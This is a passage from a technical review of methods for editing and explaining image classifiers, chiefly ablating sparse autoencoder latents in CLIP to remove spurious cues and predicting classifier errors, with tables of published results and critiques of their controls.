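A person can remove a concept from the classifier knowing only that it is a bad basis for classification, and the change applies to every future image. Correcting a concept's score affects only one image, and the person must know the right score for that image. A radiologist who corrects a model's score for bone spurs, for example, is giving it new information about the patient. Better accuracy after such corrections therefore doesn't mean that the classifier will do better on uncorrected images.

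Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested correction on a large scale in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model uses two trained layers instead of a sparse autoencoder. One turns CLIP's image embedding into concept scores, and the other does the same for the text embedding of each class name. To score a class, the model multiplies the image and text scores for each concept and adds up the five largest products.

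An object detector supplied the concept labels. For every test image, Shi and colleagues raised the score of each concept labelled as present by a fixed amount, equal to half the 90th percentile of the positive scores. As a control, they shuffled which concepts the labels referred to, keeping the number of labels per image the same. The accuracies (in %) were:

| | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 81.74 | 76.46 |
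| Correct labels | 87.06 | 83.16 |
| Shuffled labels | 81.08 | 53.54 |

On ImageNet, the correction fixed 41% of the errors and made 2.7% of the correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 2,660 images out of 50,000. On CUB, it fixed 61% of the errors and made 9.9% of the correct answers wrong. Shuffling removed the benefit on both datasets, so raising arbitrary concept scores does not explain the gains.

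An increase four times as large pushed accuracy below its starting point on both datasets, to 77.3% on ImageNet and 71.7% on CUB. Replacing all the concept scores with yes-or-no labels lowered accuracy to 49.4% on ImageNet and 58.6% on CUB. Shi and colleagues point out that this replacement discards the strength of each concept and treats everything the detector missed as absent.

The control does not rule out another explanation. When Shi and colleagues labelled the training images, they used the detector to check only for concepts listed for each image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the labels also contain information about the true class, and shuffling destroys that information along with the meaning of the concepts.

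Another of their results suggests that this matters. Removing every concept outside the true class's list raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%, almost as much as the correction did. That edit uses the true class but no information about which of the listed concepts are visible. A more informative control would shuffle labels only among concepts listed for the same class.

Shi and colleagues also tried editing the classifier itself. Their model sometimes mistook a barber chair for a barbershop, partly because the concept "a customer" counted more towards "barbershop". Setting the concept's score to the same value for both classes corrected five predictions in a sample of 100 images and introduced two new errors. Unlike the concept corrections, this edit doesn't require anyone to label new images first.

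## Can a spurious cue be removed inside the image encoder?

To remove a cue inside the image encoder, the researcher picks the latents that represent it, subtracts their contributions from an activation, and runs the remaining layers as usual. This edit changes the embedding, so it can affect any model that uses the encoder, including zero-shot CLIP and an ordinary linear probe, whereas deleting a weight in a bottleneck classifier affects only that classifier.

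### The edit and its effect on a class score

Let $z$ be an activation vector, and let $S$ be the set of latents to remove. Setting these latents to zero changes the reconstruction from $\hat{z}$ to $\hat{z} - \sum_{i \in S} a_i d_i$. Adding back the reconstruction error, as Stevens and colleagues do, gives

$$z' = \Big(\hat{z} - \sum_{i \in S} a_i d_i\Big) + (z - \hat{z}) = z - \sum_{i \in S} a_i d_i$$

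The reconstruction cancels out, so an edit that removes no latents leaves the encoder unchanged. But any part of the cue that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in the activation. In a vision transformer, the researcher subtracts the removed latents' contributions separately from each patch vector and from the class token.

At the final embedding, the effect on a linear probe follows directly. With weights $w_k$ for class $k$, the change in the class score is

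$$w_k \cdot z' - w_k \cdot z = -\sum_{i \in S} a_i\,(w_k \cdot d_i)$$

In the toy example from the first section, "water" has activation 1 and dictionary vector $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$. Removing it lowers the score of a probe with weights $(2,\ 1,\ 0)$ by 0.6, from 4.5 to 3.9. Deleting "water" from a copy of the probe built on the latents has the same effect, so editing the encoder at this point is equivalent to editing the bottleneck. For zero-shot classification, caption embeddings of length 1 replace $w_k$. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the edited embedding, but that length is the same for every class, so it doesn't change which class scores highest.

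Earlier layers have no such formula. If $g$ stands for the remaining layers, the change is $w_k \cdot (g(z') - g(z))$, and $g$ is not linear. Suppose a later unit computes $\max(0,\ x - 1)$ and the cue contributes 0.5 to $x$. Removing the cue lowers the unit's output by 0.5 when $x = 2$, by 0.2 when $x = 1.2$, and not at all when $x = 0.8$. With self-attention, changing one patch's vector also changes how much it contributes to the other patches' vectors. The effect therefore varies from image to image, and removing two latents together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Finding the effect requires running the remaining layers.

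An early edit may still be worthwhile, because cues spread through the network. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) paired each image with a version that lacked the cue. At each layer, it replaced the vectors at the cue's location with those from the cue-free version and measured how much of the cue's effect on the prediction this undid. In a vision transformer trained on Waterbirds, the replacement typically undid little of the effect beyond 57% of the network's depth. The best edit before that point gave a worst-group accuracy 8.6 points higher than the best edit after it. Ablating latents isn't limited to the cue's location, since it can remove the cue from any patch where the chosen latents are active, but it too may work better in some layers than in others.

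### Choosing latents by their response to the cue

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of edit on zero-shot CLIP with a 12-layer image encoder. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 latents on the output of each layer, some using ImageNet and others using the task's own images.

One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The other was to predict the gender labels in CelebA, with blond hair as the spurious cue. This reverses the usual CelebA task, which *SegDebias* (2025) describes as predicting hair colour with gender as the spurious cue.

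Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the training images into those with the cue, $A$, and those without it, $\bar{A}$.
2. Select every latent whose average activation is higher on $A$ than on $\bar{A}$ by more than a threshold $\tau$.
3. Ablate the selected latents on the validation images, and repeat this for thresholds from 0.000001 to 1.
4. Keep the best threshold and measure accuracy on the test images.

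They defined the "best" threshold in two ways. Under the strict definition, it must maximise both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed definition gives priority to the worst group and allows accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%.

The procedure doesn't use the latents' names, so wrong names can't affect it. It needs a cue label for every training image, and step 3 needs cue and class labels for the validation images.

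The selection rule also doesn't reliably separate the cue from the class. Waterbirds appear in 85% of the Waterbirds training images with a water background, but in less than 2% of those with a land background (see the group counts in the first section). A latent that responded only to waterbirds, whatever the background, would therefore easily pass step 2, and ablating it would remove evidence about the bird. In CelebA, most blond people are women, so a latent for women's faces could pass too. Ablating that latent would push blond men towards the correct label without removing any information about hair. Comparing images with and without the cue within each class would avoid this problem.

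### Results by layer

Before editing, CLIP's accuracy on CelebA was 92.78% overall and 77.78% on the worst group. On Waterbirds it was 68.81% overall and 22.43% on the worst group. The table gives worst-group accuracy (in %) for the best autoencoder at each layer, counting layers from 0 as Joseph and colleagues do:

| Layer | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
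|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.78 | 77.78 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| 0 | 79.44 | 81.67 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| 1 | 78.89 | 80.56 | 22.43 | 30.84 |
| 2 | 79.44 | 82.78 | 24.61 | 24.61 |
| 3 | 78.89 | 83.33 | 24.14 | 33.96 |
| 4 | 80.00 | 80.56 | 23.21 | 27.73 |
| 5 | 78.89 | 80.56 | 22.74 | 36.60 |
| 6 | 80.00 | 81.11 | 22.43 | 33.18 |
| 7 | 81.11 | 84.44 | 22.43 | 28.66 |
| 8 | 81.11 | 85.56 | 22.43 | 24.92 |
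| 9 | 79.44 | 86.67 | 22.74 | 22.74 |
| 10 | 80.00 | 83.89 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| 11 | 80.56 | 83.33 | 22.43 | 23.83 |

On CelebA, the strict edit raised worst-group accuracy by at most 3.3 points. All the CelebA figures in the table fit a worst group of 180 images, so this gain is probably six more images classified correctly. The relaxed edit raised worst-group accuracy by up to 8.9 points, or 16 images, and in that case overall accuracy also rose, to 94.72%.

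On Waterbirds, the strict edit raised worst-group accuracy by at most 2.2 points and left it unchanged in seven of the 12 layers. The relaxed edit raised it by up to 14.2 points, but only to 36.6%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between the two classes.

The Waterbirds results may be weak partly because Joseph and colleagues defined the cue as a water background. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, as is usual for this dataset, those pictures contain no water to remove. The harmful cue in them is the land, but the rule selects latents that are more active on water.

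Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues, such as backgrounds, are easiest to isolate in early layers, and local cues, such as blond hair, in later layers. The layers that worked best are consistent with this, as is the tendency of background information to spread. But they tested only one cue of each kind, so any other difference between the two datasets could explain the pattern.

Their main results also make one edit look better than it was. For layer 2 on Waterbirds, they list an overall accuracy of 71.95% beside a worst-group accuracy of 24.61%, but their full results show that these figures come from two different autoencoders. The one with 71.95% overall accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 21.65%, slightly below the unedited model's.

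### Do the gains exceed the controls?

Joseph and colleagues chose the threshold on the validation images, as they should, but they appear to have picked the best autoencoder type and layer from the test results. That means taking the highest of 58 results on CelebA and 36 on Waterbirds for each version of the edit, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Choosing the layer on the validation images too would have avoided this. The peak figures are probably too high, but the CelebA improvement is unlikely to be luck alone, because the best autoencoder improved results for the worst group in every layer.

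Joseph and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen latents, and with ordinary neurons that they selected by the same rule. These were the highest worst-group accuracies in any layer (in %):

| | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.78 | 77.78 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| Selected latents | 81.11 | 86.67 | 24.61 | 36.60 |
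| Random latents | 77.78 | 78.89 | 22.43 | 22.59 |
| Selected neurons | 78.89 | 80.56 | 22.43 | 22.43 |

The selected latents did better than both controls in every column. They also had more chances to do well, because there were up to five versions of the autoencoders and only one of the neurons. This doesn't explain the gap in the relaxed results, because the best figures for both datasets came from the same type of autoencoder, a standard ReLU one trained on ImageNet.

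The random control is weak, though, because most latents are inactive in any given image, so ablating random ones changes very little. A better control would draw random latents that are about as active as the selected ones. The neuron results on Waterbirds are also less informative than they look. Overall and worst-group accuracy both stayed exactly at their starting values in all 12 layers, which suggests that the threshold search removed no neurons.

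### Removing written words

Joseph and colleagues had more success against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an image. CLIP responds to text in images, so a picture with "tiger" written on it may get the label "tiger". They added words to ImageNet images and selected latents in the last layer that were more active on the altered images. They then included latents with similar dictionary vectors, for a total of 495, about 1% of the dictionary.

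Ablating these latents raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix, a method that adds a trained token to CLIP's text input, did about as well, reaching 73%, 66% and 83% on the same sets. Using both methods gave 73%, 67% and 88%.

This cue suits the method unusually well. A script can add words to images, so no one has to label the cue by hand. The images with and without the cue also show the same objects, so the selection rule can separate the cue from the class.

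### Other edits to CLIP

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, edited the same CLIP encoder on Waterbirds, but with a trained linear probe as the classifier. They selected latents that mattered for training images with one type of background but not the other, and replaced their activations with average values. They compared sparse autoencoders with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a dictionary that imitates part of each layer's computation, and each of its latents can contribute to several later layers. The accuracies (in %) were:

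| | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98 | 48 |
| Random highly active latents | 100 | 22 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 99 | 53 |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 97 | 56 |
| SpLiCE, with background words removed by hand | 97 | 60 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 95 | 71 |

The sparse autoencoders gained only 5 and 8 points, less than SpLiCE, which uses word embeddings as its dictionary and changes only the final representation. In the random control, removing randomly chosen but highly active latents switched many waterbirds to the landbird class, so an edit can shift the balance between classes without removing any particular cue. A shift toward the waterbird class would look like an improvement for waterbirds on land. Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy for landbirds on water, the group that such a shift would most likely hurt.

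Simpler decompositions can also remove background cues. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* uses only 50 learned concepts at the final embedding of a CLIP encoder of the same type. Removing the background concepts raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) finds concepts without images. It decomposes CLIP's weight matrices into components, matches them to words and removes those related to backgrounds. It reports a significant improvement on the same dataset.

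The way an edit handles the reconstruction error may also matter. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tried to remove gender from CLIP embeddings of CelebA faces while keeping hair colour. They measured how well the edited embeddings ranked faces by hair colour in the worst group, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original embeddings scored 0.755. Ablating gender latents and using the reconstruction lowered the score to 0.528, barely better than chance. This edit discards the reconstruction error, which may account for part of the drop.

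Bărbălau and colleagues did better by removing a single direction. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender from a few latents' inputs to the activation function, which are linear functions of the embedding $z$. They combined the latents' encoder weights into one vector $v$ and computed

$$z' = z - \frac{v \cdot z}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

This removed the embedding's entire component along $v$ and gave a score of 0.629. A further adjustment, meant to protect hair colour, restored the score to 0.752 but left more gender bias in image search results. An ordinary linear probe for gender would also supply a direction to remove, so this approach does not require a dictionary.

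In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) ablated latents to make image searches more balanced. They trained autoencoders on the last layer of CLIP's encoders without demographic labels, but used the labels to find latents that were active for at least 90% of one group and not for the others. They then mixed the edited reconstruction with the original vector, which keeps part of the reconstruction error and part of the cue.

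For searches that named occupations, the gender imbalance score (lower is better) was 33.5 before editing. Editing the image encoder reduced it to 21.5, and editing the text encoder reduced it to 16.2. Bend-VLM, which uses no dictionary, reached 10.2. For searches that named activities, editing the image encoder did not improve the score. With a larger CLIP model, editing the image encoder worked better than editing the text encoder, so which encoder is better to edit depends on the model.

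### Comparison with retraining the last layer

The labels that Joseph and colleagues used would also allow a much simpler correction, deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR keeps the encoder fixed and trains a new final layer on a small set of images in which every combination of class and cue is equally common. In these images the cue doesn't help predict the class, so the new layer is unlikely to rely on it much.

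The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (in %) and includes group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels:

| Method | Source | Model before correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent ablation, relaxed | Joseph and colleagues | Zero-shot CLIP | 22.4 | 36.6 |
| Latent ablation, best sparse autoencoder | Chen and colleagues | Linear probe on CLIP | 48 | 56 |
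| DFR | Wang and Lu | Networks trained on Waterbirds | 75.8 | 89.8 |
| Group DRO | Wang and Lu | Networks trained on Waterbirds | 75.8 | 91.0 |
| DFR | Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE* | Network trained on Waterbirds | 73.2 | 92.9 |

The "before" figure for group DRO comes from a network with ordinary training, since group DRO trains its own network instead of correcting an existing one. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists a similar worst-group accuracy for group DRO, 91.4%. On CelebA, Luo and colleagues list 88.3% for DFR and 44.6% for ordinary training. The CelebA figures are for predicting hair colour, so they aren't comparable with Joseph and colleagues' results for gender.

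The final accuracies on Waterbirds are not directly comparable either, because the networks in the last three rows were trained on Waterbirds images and zero-shot CLIP had no training on the task. Part of CLIP's poor accuracy may come from captions that describe the two bird types badly, which no background edit would fix. A fair test would compare ablating latents with training a new linear probe on balanced groups, using the same CLIP encoder and labelled images for both. Joseph and colleagues compared their edit only with random latents and neurons, and Chen and colleagues compared theirs only with random latents and other dictionaries.

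Correcting the classifier can work on CLIP embeddings. *HSFM* (2026), which adjusts the embeddings used to train a linear classifier, reports better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with CLIP. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the choice of how to balance the classes for retraining had only a modest effect on average accuracy but a much larger one on worst-group accuracy.

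Wang and Lu provide evidence that an edit inside the encoder can beat retraining the last layer. They trained a small network to predict what the vectors at the cue's location would be without the cue, then replaced the original vectors with its predictions at a layer chosen for each image. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.8%, compared with 89.8% for DFR on the same models. However, the method doesn't use a dictionary, and it needs an outline of the cue in every test image as well as training pairs with and without the cue.

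When many classifiers share an encoder, one edit to the encoder could work for all of them, whereas each classifier would need its own retraining. To test this, researchers would have to choose the latents and threshold on one task and measure the result on another.

### Does an edit carry over to another dictionary?

A list of latents to ablate, like a latent's name, applies only to the trained dictionary it came from. Researchers usually match latents between two dictionaries by how similar their dictionary vectors are, but two latents with similar vectors can be active in different places.

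Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents have the same effect when ablated. Li trained five autoencoders, differing only in their random start, for each of three set-ups with DINOv2 or SigLIP. He sampled 128 latents from each autoencoder and matched them with latents in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per set-up. If $\delta$ is the change in the encoder's output after ablating a latent, and $\delta'$ is the change after ablating its match, the error is

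$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

with both sums over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. For example, a match that changes the output in the same direction but by half as much has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Latents per dictionary | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four other dictionaries |
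|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random dictionary vectors or when Li shuffled the matches between trained latents, so the passes reflect real agreement between dictionaries. But in the middle of DINOv2, almost nine out of ten single-latent edits did not carry over.

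Splitting explains few of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each latent's contribution with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other dictionary. This raised the number of passes in the middle layer from 304 to only 345.

A cheaper check compares what the two latents add at the layer where the edit takes place. With dictionary vectors of length 1, the error at that layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

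where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the dictionary vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the latents' activations across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. Suppose two latents have equal strength, $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.9$. The error is $2 - 1.71 = 0.29$, so the pair fails even though the vectors are nearly identical. Predicting the outcome from this error was wrong for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in any set-up.

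Li's experiments did not include CLIP or edits that remove many latents at once. A large set of latents might transfer between dictionaries better than individual latents do, if the two dictionaries divide the same information differently. Joseph and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, because even repeating their whole selection procedure on another dictionary often gave a different result. With the relaxed edit at layer 5 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 36.6%, 25.6% or 22.4%, depending on the autoencoder, though the autoencoders differed in type or training data as well as in random initialization.

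More consistent dictionaries might help. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a separate search for the best activations for each input. Across training runs, the resulting dictionary vectors were 17.6% more consistent, and the activations 35.9% more consistent, than the average for six types of sparse autoencoder. Both improvements reduce the error in Li's formula. Until someone tests edits on such dictionaries, anyone who retrains an autoencoder should select the latents again and repeat the worst-group test.

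## Can latents explain and predict a classifier's errors?

Predicting an error means judging, without the correct label, that a classifier's answer is probably wrong. Explaining the error means finding what caused it, and correcting it means making the classifier give the right answer. A method can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. For example, if a classifier often misclassifies blurry photographs, blur predicts its errors fairly well but doesn't show why the classifier mistook a particular truck for a car.

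### Tracing an error to one feature

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) explained errors with a network's ordinary neurons, before sparse autoencoders were common in this field. They kept a trained network fixed and replaced its final layer with a sparse linear one. On ImageNet, this lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. When they kept only the ten largest weights per class, the sparse version still reached 69.8%, while the original fell to 58.5%. Someone who reads those ten features for each class therefore sees most of what the sparse classifier uses.

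Suppose the classifier assigns an image to class $p$ when the correct class is $l$. Each feature $i$, with activation $f_i$, gets the score

$$\gamma_i = (w_{pi} - w_{li})\, f_i$$

The feature with the highest score pushed the classifier most strongly toward the wrong class. The counterfactual test sets that feature to zero and checks whether the classifier switches to the correct class.

In the invented junkyard example from the section on building classifiers, the classifier scored "junkyard" at 3.8 and "car park" at 1.7. If the picture showed a car park, the feature most responsible for the error would be "corrosion", with a score of $(1.5 + 0.3) \times 2.0 = 3.6$. Setting it to zero lowers "junkyard" to 0.8 and raises "car park" to 2.3, which corrects the answer.

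On ImageNet, zeroing a single feature per image fixed over 30% of the sparse classifier's errors. Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could see what had triggered the feature. They used a network trained to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause errors), because its features are easier to visualise. This network classified 57.7% of the test images correctly, and in 26% of its errors a single feature was decisive.

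They sampled 1,330 of those errors. Annotators saw the misclassified image and two synthetic pictures, each generated to activate one feature strongly. One picture represented the feature that most favoured the correct class, and the other represented either the decisive feature for the wrong class or a random feature. Without seeing class names, annotators chose every picture that matched the image, and then the one that matched it better.

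| Feature shown beside the one for the correct class | Matched the image | Better match |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive feature for the wrong class | 70.7% | 60.1% |
| Random feature | 16.6% | 10.6% |

So in most of these images, the feature responded to something people could also see. But the 70.7% applies only to the 26% of errors that zeroing one feature would fix, which suggests that people could recognise a single decisive feature in about 18% of all the network's errors. The control is also weak because a random feature may barely be active in the image, as with Joseph and colleagues' random latents.

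If zeroing a feature fixes an error, the error depended on that feature, but the feature may not have been at fault. If "junkyard" had won by only 0.3, removing "toaster", which added 0.4 to its lead, would also have corrected the answer. Like Ding and colleagues' edits to faces, the test needs the correct label, so it can't correct new images.

Wong and colleagues also edited the images themselves. Annotators had described "water" as a pattern behind the class "snorkel", and "chain-link fence" as one behind "ballplayer". When the researchers pasted these patterns into photographs of other things, the classifier changed its predictions to "snorkel" and "ballplayer". This is more direct evidence that visible patterns cause the errors, although the researchers made the edits by hand and show only a few examples.

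Sharma (2026) combined both kinds of test with sparse autoencoders in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Sharma blurred image patches and suppressed latents in an aircraft classifier, and measured how each change affected its class scores and confidence. Some latents matched recognisable aircraft parts, but others responded to several unrelated things, and latents could be located only roughly in the image.

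### Attributing CLIP's decisions to latents

Zero-shot CLIP has no trained weights that connect latents to classes, so its decisions need another way of assigning credit. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained autoencoders with 30,000 latents on the class token in CLIP's last layer. They estimated how much the similarity $y$ between an image and a class name would fall if latent $j$ were zero:

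$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

This attribution is the latent's activation multiplied by the rate at which the similarity changes with that activation. One pass through the calculation gives the attributions of all latents, whereas ablation would need a separate pass for each.

For a dictionary at the final embedding $z$, with dictionary vectors of length 1 and a class-name embedding $t$, the attribution is

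$$R_j = \frac{a_j}{\lVert z \rVert}\big(\cos(d_j, t) - y \cos(d_j, z)\big)$$

(Dreyer and colleagues' autoencoder comes before a normalising step, which adds another scaling factor.) The subtracted term is needed because removing a latent also changes the embedding's length, and cosine similarity divides by that length.

Take an embedding of length 20 with a similarity of 0.25 to the class name, and two invented latents:

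| | Activation | Cosine with class name | Cosine with image | Attribution | Exact fall in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Latent B | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.005 |

Latent B is twice as active, but removing it hardly matters. Dreyer and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They removed latents in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly the similarity fell, then restored them in the same order. Attributions based on the rate of change did best overall. Ranking latents by activation alone did poorly, so a list of the most active latents is a poor explanation of a decision. In the two largest encoders, the most active latent sometimes seemed to contribute nothing or even to count against the class.

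To find unexpected cues, they searched ImageNet in four steps:

1. For each class, calculate every latent's attribution on images of that class, and record the mean and standard deviation.
2. Find images of other classes whose similarity to the class name is also high.
3. Flag any latent whose attribution on those images is more than three standard deviations above its mean.
4. Inspect the flagged latents by hand.

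The search found 232 failure cases of four types. Dreyer and colleagues then tested whether a longer description of the class helped CLIP to separate true images from the misleading ones. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a random true image scores higher than a random misleading one:

| Type of failure | Cases | Change in AUROC with a longer description |
|---|---|---|
| Word with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.135 |
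| Compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.060 |
| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.068 |
| Spurious correlation | 57 | −0.001 |

Two thirds of the cases come from an ambiguous class name. Rewording the name helps with those but not with spurious correlations, and the gain for writing in the image is uncertain (standard error 0.038). Linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings handled ambiguous names and written words better than zero-shot CLIP, but spurious cues misled them more easily.

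Not all of these cases are classification errors, because an image can be highly similar to the wrong class name and even more similar to the right one. Explaining an error would mean subtracting the correct class's attributions from those of the predicted class, as with the class scores of a linear classifier.

Dreyer and colleagues tested an attribution by editing medical images. They trained a linear classifier to separate melanomas from other lesions, using embeddings from a version of CLIP for skin lesions. Two of the most influential latents responded to red or pink backgrounds and counted against melanoma. When the researchers made the test images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier evidently relied on redness, but the edit changed the lesion as well as the skin around it, so it doesn't show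 that the background alone was responsible. Retraining the classifier with random shifts along a "red" direction in the embeddings reduced the fall in melanoma accuracy from 20.6 points to 5.1.

### Predicting errors from latents

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses latents to predict whether zero-shot CLIP's answer is wrong. An autoencoder with 49,152 latents takes the patch and class-token vectors from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. The method averages each latent's activation over these vectors, keeps the 300 largest averages and sets the rest to zero. A five-layer network then assigns the image to one of four categories: a correct answer, an error on an ordinary image, an error on a corrupted image, or an error caused by an adversarial attack.

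Training has three stages:

1. Train the autoencoder on ImageNet in the usual way.
2. Keep it fixed and train the five-layer network on images labelled with the four categories.
3. Train both together, adding the classification loss to the autoencoder's usual loss.

Ma and colleagues used images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They corrupted some with noise, blur, spatter or stronger colours, and attacked others by changing pixels slightly or adding a patch. They built the test set in a similar way, so the results don't show how well the method recognises errors caused by other kinds of corruption or attack.

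With the three error categories combined, AUROC is the probability that the method rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. The results (in %) were:

| Input to the error predictor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's dense embeddings | 77.6 | 68.2 | 64.6 |
| Latents, without stage 3 | 82.1 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| Latents, all three stages (FailSAE) | 93.9 | 85.6 | 81.4 |
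| The image itself (SuperMentor) | 91.7 | 80.6 | 77.6 |

SuperMentor, an earlier method with no dictionary, was the strongest competitor. FailSAE beat it by 2 to 5 points.

Replacing dense embeddings with ordinary latents gained 4.5 to 5.6 points, and training the autoencoder to recognise errors gained another 11.2 to 12.2. Ma and colleagues conclude from the comparison with dense embeddings that sparse decomposition is essential. However, the larger gain came from a training stage that adjusts about 38 million weights in the autoencoder's encoder alone and uses additional labelled images, and the dense version had no comparable layer to train. A fairer control would add a layer of the same size to the dense version, without requiring it to be sparse or to reconstruct anything.

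Keeping more than 300 latents did not help. On CIFAR-100, accuracy across the four categories was 76.8% with 300 latents, 74.9% with 500 and 74.5% with all of them. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the differences were at most one percentage point. The strongest latents therefore contain most of the useful information, although which latents are strongest varies from image to image.

Even with an AUROC of 81.4%, the method misses many errors. Ma and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 64.6% on ImageNet at a true-positive rate of 95%. If correct answers count as the positives, as is usual for confidence scores, a threshold that accepts 95% of right answers also accepts 64.6% of wrong ones. Given 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, the method would flag 35 of the right answers and 106 of the wrong ones as errors, missing the other 194.

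The most obvious baseline is missing. CLIP already produces a probability for the class it chooses, and a low probability is a sign of a possible error. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, measured how well this works on ordinary images with CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder. FailSAE's results for the same encoder are slightly lower, but come from a mixture that includes corrupted and attacked images:

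| AUROC with ViT-B/32 (in %) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own probability, ordinary images | 88.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| FailSAE, mixed images | 87.9 | 78.9 | 75.0 |

Ma and colleagues' mixture may well be harder than ordinary ImageNet images. Nguyen and colleagues' ORCA-R method checks whether the written concepts that best match an image all belong to the same class. It scored 80.9% on ordinary ImageNet images in their tests, but 60.5% on the mixture, with a different encoder. The score for CLIP's own probability might fall as much on the mixture, so the table doesn't show whether FailSAE is better or worse than CLIP's probability.

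FailSAE also ignores the class names. Suppose CLIP labels a photograph of an American Eskimo dog "Siberian husky". That is an error if both breeds are among the classes, but if the only classes were "dog" and "cat", CLIP would probably be right. The image's latents are the same in both cases, so they can't determine whether the answer is wrong. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that an error predictor also needs the text embeddings. Its predictor takes the image embedding, the embedding of the predicted class name, and a mixture of all the class-name embeddings weighted by their relevance to the image. It doesn't use a sparse autoencoder. It predicted errors clearly better than CLIP's own probability did, which many earlier methods had struggled to do. Ma and colleagues cite *ViLU* but did not compare FailSAE with it.

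### What changes when CLIP is wrong

Ma and colleagues present FailSAE as an interpretable error predictor. Its inputs are latents, some of which people can recognise, but it combines up to 300 latents in a five-layer network. The effect of one latent depends on the others, so nobody can tell from the inputs why FailSAE made a prediction. A linear layer would have made the reasons readable, and the attribution method of Dreyer and colleagues could at least estimate each latent's influence.

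Their explanation of errors comes from a separate comparison of active latents. For each latent, they took the ten images that activated it most and calculated the entropy of their class labels:

$$e_i = -\sum_c p_{ic} \log p_{ic}$$

where $p_{ic}$ is the share of the ten images that belong to class $c$. The entropy is zero if all ten belong to one class, and highest if they belong to ten different classes. Ma and colleagues call latents with low entropy class-specific, and describe those with high entropy as ambiguous or related to style. They then counted both types among the 1,000 latents that were most often active:

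| CLIP's answer | Class-specific | Ambiguous or stylistic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 703 | 297 |
| Wrong, ordinary image | 586 | 414 |
| Wrong, corrupted image | 616 | 384 |
| Wrong, attacked image | 627 | 373 |

They conclude that class-specific concepts weaken and ambiguous ones strengthen when CLIP makes an error. For example, a latent for the underside of a triumphal arch was no longer among the most active when CLIP misclassified corrupted pictures of arches. Every row adds up to 1,000, so the fall in one column and the rise in the other are the same finding. The counts also measure how often latents are active, not how strongly.

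The pattern is plausible, but it has several possible causes. For example, the classes where CLIP makes more errors may have fewer latents of their own. Comparing right and wrong answers within each class would control for this. Class-specific latents also include those for the wrong class, such as a latent for cars that helps CLIP mistake a truck for a car.

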